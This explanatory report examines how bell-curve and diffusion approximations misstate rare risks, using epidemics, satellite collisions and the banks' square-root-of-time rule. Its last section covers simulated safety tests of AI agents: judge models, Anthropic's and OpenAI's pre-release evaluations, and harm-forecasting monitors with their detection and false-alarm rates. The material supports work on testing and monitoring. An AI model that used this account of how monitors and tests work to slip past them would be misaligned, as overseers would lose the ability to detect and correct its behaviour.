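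Comparing forecasts with real outcomes can expose a shared error that disagreement between models misses. Singh multiplied the released simulator's predicted spread by a correction factor for each horizon, fitting the factors on nine recordings and testing them on another. This brought coverage at one standard deviation close to the 68% expected under a bell curve. But after 100 steps, 16% of outcomes still fell outside two standard deviations, about three times the expected 5%, because the errors had heavy tails.

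## Do these approximations always understate the danger?

These approximations don't always understate the danger. A bell curve that understates the risk of crossing a distant threshold often overstates the risk of crossing a nearer one, and some approximations make rare disasters look far too likely. The direction of the error depends on how far away the threshold is, how the system behaves before reaching it, and where the uncertainty comes from.

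### A nearer threshold

In the drone example, 0.1% of drones end up about 100 metres from the landing pad, and the matched bell curve has a standard deviation of 3.3 metres. The curve gives almost no chance of a drone ending up more than 50 metres away. The table uses nearer thresholds and counts only deviations in the direction of the lost drones.

| Threshold | True chance of exceeding it | Chance according to the matched curve |
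|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.23% | 19% |
| 5 m | 0.10% | 7.0% |
| 10 m | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| 15 m | 0.10% | 1 in 290,000 |
| 20 m | 0.10% | 1 in a billion |

The curve overstates the risk by a factor of 70 at 5 metres, is correct at slightly more than 10 metres, and understates the risk by a factor of a million at 20 metres.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the few lost drones account for 91% of it. A single bell curve with the same variance is wider than the actual spread of the ordinary drones, so it makes moderate deviations look too common. It is still far too narrow to give a realistic probability of deviations as large as those of the lost drones.

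Smooth distributions show the same pattern. For the heavy-tailed distribution in the first section, the bell curve overstates the tail probability up to about 2.1 standard deviations and understates it beyond that. In the growth example, moment matching gives a 27% chance of exceeding 3, when the true chance is 14%. Its estimate is about right at 5 and too low beyond that.

The mean and variance alone don't determine whether the approximation understates or overstates the danger. Under a bell curve, the chance of an outcome more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean is one in a million, but the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 4.2% with the same mean and variance.

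A bell curve can overstate the probability of very distant events if the disturbances have a maximum size. Suppose a robot moves 1 cm left or right at random at each of 100 steps. Its final position has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot ends 100 cm to the right only if it moves right at every step, which has a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹. The bell curve gives 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is about ten million times too high.

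The direction of linearization's error is easier to predict if the final state is a convex function of the random shocks (its graph curves upwards), as in the growth example. The tangent then lies on or below the function everywhere, so any shocks that take the tangent above a threshold also take the true state above it. Linearization therefore never overstates the chance of exceeding a threshold. If the function curves downwards, as when growth levels off, linearization never understates that chance. Both rules reverse for the chance of falling below a threshold.

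### Extinction comes too soon

The diffusion approximation is a common shortcut for modeling populations, which gain or lose one individual at a time. It replaces these jumps with continuous random motion that has the same mean and variance over any short interval. In effect, it matches moments for each small change rather than for the whole distribution.

*Extinction times for birth-death processes* (Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, 2005) compares this shortcut with exact results for a simple epidemic. In a population of N people, n are infected. Each infected person recovers at rate 1 and infects others at rate Λ(1 − n/N), where Λ is the infection parameter. If Λ is above 1, the number of infected people stays near N(1 − 1/Λ) for a long time, until an unusual run of recoveries brings it to zero.

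For large N, the average time until then grows roughly as exp(cN). The exact exponent is

c = ln Λ − 1 + 1/Λ

while the diffusion gives

c = 2(Λ − 1)/Λ − (4/Λ) ln((Λ + 1)/2)

The two exponents are close, but multiplying a small difference by N can make it matter a great deal.

| Infection parameter Λ | Exact exponent | Diffusion exponent | Error factor they imply for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
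| 1.5 | 0.0721 | 0.0716 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.189 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.409 | 8 × 10⁹ |

Doering and colleagues report that the diffusion approximation predicts an extinction time about 10⁷ times too short for a population of 1,000. They do not state the infection parameter Λ for this figure, but their formulas give an error of that size when Λ is about 2.7.

The diffusion approximation predicts extinction too soon, so it overstates the danger to an endangered species and understates how long an epidemic is likely to last.

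Below the typical level of 500 infected people, the exact model makes each number of infected people less likely than the next higher number by a factor of roughly ρ, the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. The diffusion's factor is exp(2(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1)), which is slightly smaller whenever ρ is above 1. With Λ = 2 and few people infected, the factors are 2 and 1.95. These small errors multiply over the hundreds of steps from 500 to zero.

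The approximation is still accurate for ordinary fluctuations, which have a standard deviation of about 22 people in this example. Within that range, ρ stays between 0.96 and 1.04, so the logarithms of the two factors differ by a negligible amount, about (ρ − 1)³/12.

This also explains why an earlier numerical check by the mathematician Johan Grasman and a colleague seemed to confirm the diffusion approximation. Doering and colleagues found that every case in that check was near the point where the population can barely sustain itself, so ρ was close to 1 all the way to extinction.

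### Large-deviation exponents

Kessler and Shnerb, in *Extinction Rates for Fluctuation-Induced Metastabilities*, studied a population in which individuals reproduce and pairs destroy each other. If the typical population is 100, a bell curve centred there is a good approximation down to about 70, roughly 2.5 standard deviations away. In general, the approximation is good within about N^(2/3) of the typical population N.

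Farther from its center, the bell curve greatly overestimates the probability of small populations and underestimates that of large ones just as badly. Kessler and Shnerb's formulas imply that the curve overestimates the probability of a population of two by a factor of more than 500 million. It therefore overstates the risk of extinction and understates the risk of a population explosion.

Their remedy is the WKB method, named after the physicists Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin. It calculates a large-deviation exponent, which is the number c in a probability that shrinks roughly as exp(−cN). For a population, the method has four steps:

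1. Write the probability of having n individuals as Pₙ = exp(Sₙ).
2. Assume that S changes smoothly with n, so each probability is a factor r times the one before it, and r changes only slowly.
3. Put this into the exact equation for births and deaths, and solve for r at each n.
4. Add up ln r from zero to the typical population.

The diffusion approximation assumes that P changes smoothly, which fails where P doubles or triples from one n to the next. The WKB method allows for such large ratios. In Kessler and Shnerb's model, it gives an exponent of 2(1 − ln 2), or about 0.61, while the bell curve gives 1/3. For a typical population of 100, the WKB probabilities were within a few percent of the exact ones almost all the way down to extinction. The method also gives the correct exponent of 0.193 for the epidemic.

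### When worse data make a collision look less likely

For a threshold such as the edge of a dock, widening a bell curve centred on the safe side always raises the estimated risk. For satellites, widening the curve can lower it, because two satellites collide only if they pass within their combined radius R. The dangerous positions form a small disc, and a wide curve puts most of its probability outside that disc.

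Suppose the tracking data suggest that two objects will miss each other by a distance D, with a standard deviation of S in each direction. If S is much larger than R, the computed chance of a collision is about

(R²/2S²) exp(−D²/2S²)

It rises until S reaches D/√2 and then falls. The table shows this for a combined radius of 5 metres and an estimated miss distance of 100 metres.

| Uncertainty S | Computed chance of collision |
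|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 in 18,000 |
| 71 m | 1 in 1,100 |
| 500 m | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5 km | 1 in 2 million |

Engineers call the fall probability dilution. It seems to mean that poor tracking makes satellites safer.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the collision probability formula is right for real variability but misleading for ignorance. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite off a collision course in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. Recomputing a fixed orbit with worse data can also lower the calculated probability, but it doesn't make a collision less likely, because the satellite's path is unchanged.

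When the uncertainty is ten times the objects' combined radius, the computed chance of a safe pass is at least 99.5%, even if they are about to collide head-on. Operators partly compensate by acting on small probabilities. Balch and colleagues examined a collision probability of 4.4 in 10,000, the threshold above which NASA treated an encounter as high risk. This threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it exceeds about 34 times. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that last limit is about 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are common.

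### The false confidence argument and its critics

Balch and colleagues' false confidence theorem extends the point to nearly every method that describes a fixed unknown quantity with a continuous probability distribution. Whatever the true value is, there is a false claim that the method will almost always rate as highly probable. The proof takes a tiny region around the true value. Because the region is so small, the method gives it little probability and gives nearly all the probability to the false claim that the true value lies outside it.

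Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, note that the existence of such claims is not in itself cause for alarm, since they may be claims that nobody cares about. They found the more extreme cases in nonlinear functions of several unknowns. The distance between two satellites is such a function, and satellite operators do care about the claim "no collision".

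Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame the combination of a nonlinear function with a flat prior, which treats all relative positions as equally likely before the data arrive. More positions are far away than close, so this prior puts more weight on a miss. They recommend a confidence distribution, which assigns confidence to ranges of values so that its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate.

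In one example, two objects collide if they pass within 2 units of each other, and the true distance is 1.99, so they will collide. The observed distance is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each direction. The flat prior gives a collision a probability of about 5%, while the confidence distribution gives it 22%. Over repeated observations of the same pass, the confidence distribution wrongly gives more than 95% confidence in a safe pass only about 5% of the time.

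In their *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021), Martin, Balch and Ferson object that this protection covers only one-sided claims, such as "the distance is below 2". If the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they concede that satellite operators need only the one-sided claim. In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2019) prefers degrees of belief that need not add up to one, so that poor data can give little support to a collision and little to a miss.

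NASA's analysts accept that a diluted probability does not show that a satellite is safe. However, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, argues that operators should not manoeuvre without clear evidence of danger, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track anyway.

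They also counted the extra work that more cautious rules would create. Two days before closest approach, 48 of the encounters they examined met the usual threshold for action. The count rose to 95 when they used the highest collision probability that any smaller uncertainty would give. It rose to 364 when they required a 95% uncertainty ellipse to stay clear of the other object, which is a version of the remedy that Balch and colleagues propose.

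Much of the disagreement arises because some people ask whether the computed probabilities are correct on average, while others ask whether they identify the encounters that will end in a collision. Suppose the true relative positions are spread evenly over a wide area. Then about one in 10,000 encounters with a computed probability of one in 10,000 ends in a collision, so the computed risk is correct on average. But if tracking is poor, the computed probability is low even for nearly every encounter that ends in a collision. An insurer could use these probabilities to estimate total losses, but an operator could not rely on them to pick out the dangerous encounters.

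It is uncertain whether the positions are spread evenly. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman expected that assuming an even spread would, if anything, understate the long-run collision rate. But when they combined the computed probabilities over four years, the total was close to a debris model's estimate for one satellite and well above it for another. They also calculated how often a probability threshold of one in 10,000 would detect a head-on collision a day ahead. The average ranged from 39% to 71% across three NASA missions.

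An alternative is to test whether the data are compatible with a collision. The test gives a p-value, which is small if the estimated miss distance is large compared with its uncertainty. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* that the computed collision probability never exceeds this p-value. This does not show that the collision probability is too low, because a p-value is not the probability of a collision.

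The p-value and the collision probability agreed on 83% of 76,225 encounters recorded by NASA when both used a threshold of one in 10,000. The p-value flagged every encounter that the collision probability did, plus 11,261 more. Raising the p-value's threshold to one in ten cut the extra alarms to 5,010, but it then missed 79 of the 315 encounters that the collision probability flagged. The data contain no collisions, so they cannot show which measure predicts them better.

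### Predicting the direction of the error

Four checks help to predict whether an approximation overstates or understates a risk:

1. Measure the threshold in predicted standard deviations, and find out which rollouts supply the variance. In a bell curve, the most extreme 1% of outcomes supply about 8% of it. If they supply far more, moment matching probably overstates risks within two standard deviations and understates those well beyond three. A small sample can miss the outliers altogether.
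2. Follow the dynamics towards the failure in question. If shocks grow or corrections weaken along the way, an approximation based on typical states probably understates the risk. If shocks shrink or the system reaches a hard limit, it probably overstates it. Check each side separately, because the errors can have opposite signs.
3. Separate lasting errors from fresh noise. Redrawing a lasting error at every step usually makes the forecast too narrow and understates the risk at a distant threshold. Treating fresh noise as a lasting error does the opposite.
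4. Check whether the dangerous states surround a single point or extend indefinitely in one direction. If they surround a point, more uncertainty can lower the computed risk. A low figure may then mean only that the data are poor.

These checks can give conflicting results. A robot with a lasting sensor error and a hard limit on each movement could be more or less dangerous than its bell curve implies, depending on how large each effect is.

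## How large has the error been where it was measured?

Satellite operators and banks use quick approximations to estimate rare losses, and researchers have checked these approximations against more accurate calculations. NASA's usual estimate of collision probability was good for almost all encounters but at least ten times too low for a few. The banks' rule for extending a one-day loss estimate to ten days gave a result that was only slightly too low in a model with rare crashes, but the error grew quickly over longer periods.

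### The two-dimensional collision probability

A NASA team called Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) watches for close approaches between the agency's uncrewed satellites and other objects. Its standard calculation dates from 1992. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) explains the steps:

1. Forecast both objects' positions at closest approach, and add their covariance matrices to get the uncertainty of the relative position.
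2. Assign all of this uncertainty to one object, treated as a point, and surround the other with a sphere as large as both objects combined.
3. Assume that the sphere moves in a straight line, so that it sweeps out a tube. The objects collide if the point lies inside the tube.
4. Look along the tube, which then appears as a circle. The collision probability is the share of a two-dimensional bell curve that falls inside the circle.

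The third dimension can be ignored because the tube is straight and extends forever in that direction. The collision formula in the previous section is the special case where the circle is small and the uncertainty is equal in both remaining directions.

The method makes three assumptions:

- The relative position at closest approach follows a single bell curve.
- The objects move past each other in straight lines.
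- The uncertainty stays constant during the encounter.

The last two are usually reasonable, because most objects pass each other at more than 10 km per second, so the encounter lasts only seconds. They can fail when two objects pass each other slowly, or when one is on a sharply curved part of its orbit.

### A reassuring test on high-risk encounters

The first assumption looks doubtful after several days of forecasting. Small errors in a satellite's speed spread its possible positions along the curved orbit, while a bell curve in ordinary x, y and z coordinates spreads them along a straight line. Three standard deviations along a circular orbit of radius a, the gap between the orbit and that line is about (3σ)²/2a, where σ is the standard deviation. If σ is 10 km in low orbit, the gap is roughly 60 metres, which is larger than most satellites.

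Ghrist and Plakalovic (2012), in *Impact of Non-Gaussian Error Volumes on Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis*, tested whether this matters. They took 248 past encounters with a collision probability of at least 1 in 10,000 and simulated each one twice, with ten million samples per satellite each time. The first simulation drew positions from the straight bell curve. The second drew from a bell curve in orbital elements, which describe the size, shape and orientation of an orbit, so its cloud of positions bent correctly. This change of coordinates is like taking the logarithm in the growth example.

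The two probabilities differed by no more than 15% in any encounter, and random sampling could explain the difference in all but one. In that encounter, the bent cloud gave a probability of 2.77 in 10,000 and the straight cloud gave 2.56 in 10,000. Even in an encounter where the cloud was strongly bent, the probability changed by only 1.8%. Ghrist and Plakalovic had expected a significant effect and had no theoretical explanation for its absence.

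Ghrist and Plakalovic's choice of encounters may be part of the explanation. With their combined radius of 20 metres and an uncertainty of 500 metres in each direction, a collision probability can reach 1 in 10,000 only if the expected miss distance is at most about two standard deviations, where the bell curve is most reliable. They did not examine encounters with lower probabilities, and they warned that one that looked safe might be much more dangerous.

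### Forty-three thousand encounters

*Implementation Recommendations and Usage Boundaries for the Two-Dimensional Probability of Collision Calculation* (Hall, 2019) extended the comparison to 43,595 encounters with a computed collision probability of at least 1 in 10 million. The reference was a plain Monte Carlo simulation that followed the objects' curved paths.

The two methods agreed well for the great majority of encounters. The table shows how often the two-dimensional estimate was much too low. The last column gives the share of all encounters that the team would have to simulate in full to catch every such case, if it selected them with a test Hall devised.

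| Estimate too low by a factor of at least | Number of encounters | Share to simulate in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 40% |
| 2.5 | 22 | 9% |
| 5 | 11 | 5% |
| 10 | 6 | 3% |

The estimate was about 300 times too low for an encounter that Hall's team had studied earlier, involving one of NASA's Van Allen satellites. Other estimates were far too high, and in several encounters the simulation produced no collisions at all. Hall concentrated on the underestimates because an overestimate only makes operators too cautious.

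The estimate was at least 2.5 times too low in about 5 of every 10,000 encounters. CARA treats an encounter as high-risk, which can lead to a manoeuvre, if its collision probability is at least 1 in 10,000. Hall points out that these serious underestimates occur at a higher rate than the collision probability the calculation is supposed to detect. If a collision had been certain in every encounter with such an underestimate, the missed risk would have averaged 5 in 10,000 per encounter, five times the high-risk threshold.

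The actual underestimates were much smaller. Suppose an encounter has a computed probability of one in a million, with a 1.4 in 10,000 chance that this is ten times too low. This possible error raises the average risk by only about 0.1%. The danger is that operators ignore a particular encounter that calls for action. If the computed probability is 1 in 2 million but 300 times too low, the correct figure is 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the threshold for action. At most ten of the 22 encounters could have been above that threshold, because only ten had a simulated probability of at least 1 in 100,000.

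The comparison could not detect the worst underestimates because it left out encounters whose probability the shortcut put below 1 in 10 million. For example, an encounter with a correct probability of 1 in 10,000 was left out if the shortcut's estimate was more than 1,000 times too low.

### A cheap test for bad estimates

If the paths are straight and the uncertainty is constant, the two-dimensional calculation should give nearly the same result at any moment around closest approach. Hall's test repeats the calculation with positions and uncertainties from slightly before and after closest approach, then measures how much the results vary. They varied by about 3% for an encounter of NASA's Aqua satellite in which the shortcut was accurate, and by a factor of more than 1,000 for the Van Allen encounter.

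All 22 serious underestimates varied by a factor of more than about six, but so did some 3,900 other encounters, or 9% of the total. If the team ran full simulations of every encounter above this cutoff, it would need about 180 for each serious underestimate it found. Hall chose the cutoff to catch all 22 cases, so it could do worse on new encounters. Even if the cutoff had been fixed in advance, catching all 22 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 13% of such cases.

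The test works because the risk in these encounters often peaks well away from closest approach. NASA describes two objects that passed at about 13 km per second while one was near the lowest point of a very elongated orbit. Nearly all the risk had accumulated by eight seconds before closest approach. The long axis of the uncertainty pointed towards the other object then but had turned away by closest approach, so the standard calculation gave a probability 15 times too low. In a slow encounter, at about 3 metres per second, the calculated probability was 330 times too low.

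NASA also reports a larger comparison of 63,603 encounters, each of which ended before the next began. The two-dimensional estimate differed from the simulation by more than chance could plausibly explain in 690 of them, about 1%. A method that accounts for the curved paths and changing uncertainty differed by that much in 66, which is about the number of false alarms expected from running the statistical test that many times.

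### Using the expensive methods only where necessary

Hall, Baars and Casali (2023), in *A Multistep Probability of Collision Computational Algorithm*, turned these findings into an automatic procedure with five methods in order of cost. It starts with the two-dimensional estimate and checks for four warning signs:

- a covariance matrix that is mathematically impossible
- a peak in risk too far from closest approach
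- an encounter that lasts too long
- a large difference between calculations with straight and curved paths

If the procedure finds a problem, it usually moves on to one of two more accurate formulas. The last two methods are Monte Carlo simulations, one with simplified orbital motion and one with the full physics.

In a test on 1.79 million encounters from 2021 and 2022, the two-dimensional estimate was sufficient for 94.7%, and the checks flagged the other 5.3%. The better formulas handled almost all the rest, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 needed simulation. About nine tenths of the flagged encounters were false alarms, in which the estimate was within 30% of the refined value. The other tenth, about 0.5% of all encounters, had larger errors, in either direction. In one of them, the correct probability was 4.4 in 100,000 and the two-dimensional estimate was more than 100 times too low.

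Hall and colleagues report no missed cases, but they had again set the cutoffs so that none occurred in the test data. They also had to use the better formulas as the reference for most encounters. The full simulation is impractical on CARA's 24-core computer for probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, and the simplified one is impractical below about 1 in 100 million. They ran the simplified simulation for encounters with a refined probability of at least 1 in 1 million, and its results agreed with those of the most accurate formula.

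Some collision risks become apparent only when the probabilities from repeated encounters are combined. NASA describes two satellites that passed close to each other four times in about five hours. Each encounter had a collision probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, which would not necessarily prompt action. After the third encounter, the upper bound on the combined collision probability exceeded 1 in 10,000.

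These comparisons measure only the error from simplifying the encounter, because the shortcut and most of the simulations start from the same forecast of positions and uncertainties at closest approach, produced by days of linearized propagation. Linearizing the propagation seems to add little error for well-tracked objects. Ghrist and Plakalovic found the error negligible when the initial uncertainty was realistic, and Hall and colleagues report that simulations starting from the last orbit measurement gave consistent results, except when slow encounters overlapped.

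But a wrong forecast of the uncertainty would affect every method. Near the Earth, the density of the upper atmosphere is a major source of error because it depends on solar activity, which is hard to predict. The US military, which supplies the orbit data, widens its covariance matrices to allow for this. The same density error can also affect both satellites. Their errors are then not independent, and simply adding the matrices is wrong.

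### The square-root-of-time rule

Banks have to hold capital against trading losses. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding over a given period. To estimate ten-day value at risk, banks have long multiplied the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

If daily returns are independent and equally variable, the variance of the T-day return is T times the daily variance, so the standard deviation is √T times as large. If returns also follow a bell curve with mean zero, the loss exceeded 1% of the time is 2.33 standard deviations, so it grows by √T too. *On time-scaling of risk and the square–root–of–time rule* (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2005) explains that banks needed such a rule because estimating the ten-day loss directly takes perhaps 300 ten-day returns, or 12 years of data. The Basel Committee, which sets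 international banking standards, therefore suggested in 1996 that banks scale up the one-day estimate.

The square-root-of-time rule can fail even if the variance grows exactly as assumed. If independent returns have a power-law tail with exponent α, extreme losses grow in proportion to T^(1/α), by the single-big-jump principle, so the square root is right only when α = 2. When α = 3, an extreme ten-day loss is only 2.15 times the one-day loss, and the rule overstates it.

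### Adding a rare crash

Daníelsson and Zigrand studied a market that usually moves smoothly but occasionally crashes. Over h years, the logarithm of the portfolio's value changes by

μh + σW + N ln δ

Here μ is the drift (the average upward trend), σ is the yearly volatility, and W is a normal variable with mean zero and variance h. N is the number of crashes, which occur at an average rate of λ per year, and δ is the fraction of the portfolio that survives each one. Returns in different periods are independent, so the variance still grows in proportion to time.

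If a crash destroys the whole portfolio (δ = 0), the loss that the portfolio exceeds with probability ε has an exact formula:

VaR(h) = −σ√h Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − ε) exp(λh)) − μh

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. A loss beyond the threshold can come from a crash or from ordinary movements. As the horizon grows, crashes account for more of the allowed probability ε, which leaves less for ordinary movements, so the threshold must move farther into the tail of the bell curve. Once the chance of a crash alone reaches ε, the formula has no finite solution, because the loss at that probability is the entire portfolio.

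The table is for a $1,000 portfolio with the volatility of the S&P 500 share index (15.84% a year), no drift and one crash every 25 years on average. The first two columns of losses are from Daníelsson and Zigrand, and the last column follows from their model.

| Trading days | Correct 1% loss | Square-root rule | Chance of exceeding the rule's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $75.70 | $73.90 | 1.14% |
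| 20 | $110.50 | $104.50 | 1.30% |
| 40 | $170.00 | $147.80 | 1.6% |
| 60 | $257.60 | $181.00 | 1.9% |

The table's caption gives a crash loss of 25%, but the figures match the formula for a total loss. Using 25% instead makes almost no difference at ten days but lowers the correct loss at 60 days to about $220.

The correct loss is 2% above the rule's figure after ten days and 42% above it after 60. After 63 days the chance of a crash passes 1%, so the correct 1% loss is the whole $1,000, while the rule gives about $185. The gap grows sooner when crashes are more frequent. With one every ten years, the correct loss is 23% above the rule's figure after 20 days.

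These errors look modest because a 1% loss is not very far into the tail. The error is much larger for the chance of losing at least half the portfolio within 60 days. In the model with total crashes, that chance is about 1%, nearly all of it from the crash. A bell curve with the same ordinary volatility gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

### Why ten days looked safe

The figures above leave out the tendency of share prices to rise. An upward drift reduces the correct loss in proportion to time, but the square-root rule multiplies the one-day drift by only √T, so it overstates the risk. Crashes make it understate the risk. With the S&P 500's historical drift of 5.48% a year and a crash every 25 years, the correct ten-day loss in the model is about $73.50 and the rule gives $73.20.

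Daníelsson and Zigrand call this cancellation at the regulators' chosen horizon "a happy coincidence". At longer horizons the two effects no longer cancel, because the effect of crashes grows faster than that of drift. At 60 days, even with drift included, the correct loss is 36% above the rule's figure.

Their results are calculated from a model with an assumed crash rate. Wang, Yeh and Cheng (2011), in *How accurate is the square-root-of-time rule in scaling tail risk*, tested the rule on data from 47 markets and found that it generally underestimated 10-day and 30-day losses. Heavy tails and dependence between successive returns appeared to distort it more than jumps did. *A novel scaling approach for unbiased adjustment of risk estimators* (2023) cites several other studies that found the rule biased.

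### What bank rules require now

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard, uses expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Unlike value at risk, this measure depends on the size of losses beyond the threshold. Banks must calculate it directly from ten-day price changes, "without scaling from a shorter horizon". They may use overlapping ten-day periods, which gives them more observations, though these are not independent. They must also base the calculation on the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a record going back at least to 2007.

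For assets that take longer than ten days to sell, the standard sets horizons of up to 120 days and still scales up the ten-day figure with a formula that uses square roots of time. In Daníelsson and Zigrand's model, the square-root rule is least accurate at longer horizons, although starting from a stressed period should offset some of the error.

These requirements apply only to banks that use their own models, and adoption has been slow. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that the European Commission postponed the new framework to see how the United States and Britain would apply it. Wood's *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already under the new rules, chose the regulators' standardised approach instead of internal models.

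### Detecting the failures

Both shortcuts worked well in ordinary conditions but failed when an assumption did not hold, such as that satellites move in straight lines or that banks' returns follow a bell curve. These failures were not visible in the shortcuts' good average record. NASA found its bad estimates only by running a calculation that needed much more computing on tens of thousands of encounters, and Daníelsson and Zigrand found the error in the banks' rule by solving a model that included crashes.

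NASA knows the laws of orbital motion, so it can simulate the curved paths that the shortcut leaves out, and a quick test can identify most encounters that need this simulation. A bank cannot calculate the rate of crashes from physical laws, and its data may contain none. If crashes occur once every 25 years on average, a year of daily returns has a 96% chance of containing no crash, and 12 years of returns have a 62% chance. A simulation based on returns that contain no crash would leave out crashes too, even if it used more computation.

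## What can a simulated safety test of a long-running AI agent show?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as running code or sending a message, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Developers test agents in simulation, where a mistake does no real damage. They can use these tests to find common failures and estimate an upper limit on how often rarer ones occur. The limit applies only to situations like the simulated ones and to runs of about the same length.

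### How the tests work

A typical test in 2025 or 2026 has five parts:

- an agent
- a simulated environment, in which another language model often plays the user
- a judge, usually a third language model, that decides whether the agent misbehaved
- a number of runs
- a cut-off, such as a maximum number of turns in the conversation

*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the main broad safety test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company runs 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model writes the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, and it can rewind a conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the behaviour on about 30 scales.

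OpenAI also starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off each conversation after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. Other language models then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most of it tested one reply at a time, and simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. OpenAI now uses the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

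Anthropic's test scenarios cover unusual situations, so the share of sessions with misbehaviour does not predict the rate in ordinary use. If all 2,300 sessions went well, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit of 1.3 in 1,000 on the failure rate for sessions of this kind. That limit assumes the sessions are independent. Each scenario has about two sessions, and if both tend to go the same way, the limit could be as high as 2.6 in 1,000. OpenAI's sample is closer to ordinary use, but the main analysis left out business customers, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so it missed much of the work that agents do.

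### Approving actions by forecasting harm

A program can also forecast harm while an agent is working and step in before it happens. Safe PILCO's check on new controllers was an early, related method. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the outcomes of robot runs to score the risk of failure. When the score is high enough, the system switches to a specialist controller. The complete systems had 59–67% fewer failures in walking and object-handling tasks, although in object handling the chosen threshold kept the specialist in control throughout. The score ranks situations by risk but is not a calibrated probability, so no threshold corresponds to a known failure rate.

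*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a Markov chain to forecast violations by language agents. The chain moves between states with fixed probabilities, and a violation is a state it cannot leave. The resulting monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. If those rates applied to whole runs and 1 run in 10,000 led to a violation, the monitor would raise about 1,250 false alarms for each correct one.

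### Sampling from an imperfect simulator

Most tests of language agents sample complete rollouts, which is plain Monte Carlo, rather than calculating how probabilities change from step to step as the Markov chain does. The errors of linearization and moment matching therefore do not carry over directly to these tests, but rare events are still hard to observe and lasting errors are still a problem. Sampling also cannot produce a disaster that the simulator leaves out.

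Many learned simulators of physical systems predict a mean and a variance for the next state, then draw that state from a bell curve. If 0.1% of drones end up far away after a single step, the bell curve gives that jump almost no probability, as in the earlier example, so even a billion rollouts would almost certainly contain no lost drone. Sampled rollouts can still show a drone that drifts away over many small steps.

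Shahid and Fleming replace the bell curve with errors from similar past situations, using 2,000 stored examples. The distribution can then take any shape, but the forecast still cannot include an error larger than the largest one stored.

More flexible simulators use a neural network to turn bell-curve noise into outcomes, but most such networks cannot produce heavy-tailed outcomes from that noise. These networks are Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that this holds for any network built from linear layers and the standard activation functions. Jaini and colleagues proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) that a Lipschitz function of light-tailed noise, such as bell-curve noise, cannot have a heavy tail.

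The reason is simple. If T is the network and z the noise, then

|T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + M|z|

The output can therefore exceed |T(0)| + Mr only if the noise exceeds r. The probability that bell-curve noise exceeds r shrinks faster than any inverse power of r as r grows, so the output cannot have a power-law tail. Adding steps does not change this, because a finite sequence of Lipschitz steps is also Lipschitz, with a larger M. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) applies the same argument to diffusion models, which turn noise into data through many small steps.

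The theorem concerns the tail in the limit, so a network with a large M can still be accurate up to a given threshold. To turn a bell curve into the heavy-tailed distribution in the first section, the network needs a slope of about 0.6 at the centre, 100 at the one-in-a-million outcome and 1,200 at the one-in-a-billion outcome. Ordinary training data contain almost no examples of outcomes that rare.

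*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes two remedies that Jaini and colleagues identified, which are to start from noise with a tail as heavy as the target's or to use a function whose slope can grow without limit. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) takes the first approach, replacing a diffusion model's bell-curve starting noise with a learned distribution. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity* instead uses a function with jumps. With any of these methods, the modeller still needs evidence of how heavy the tail is.

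This theorem does not limit language models in the same way, because they choose each piece of text from a list of options with assigned probabilities. But those probabilities can be wrong for rare behaviour, and many programs exclude the least likely options before choosing.

### Language models in place of users

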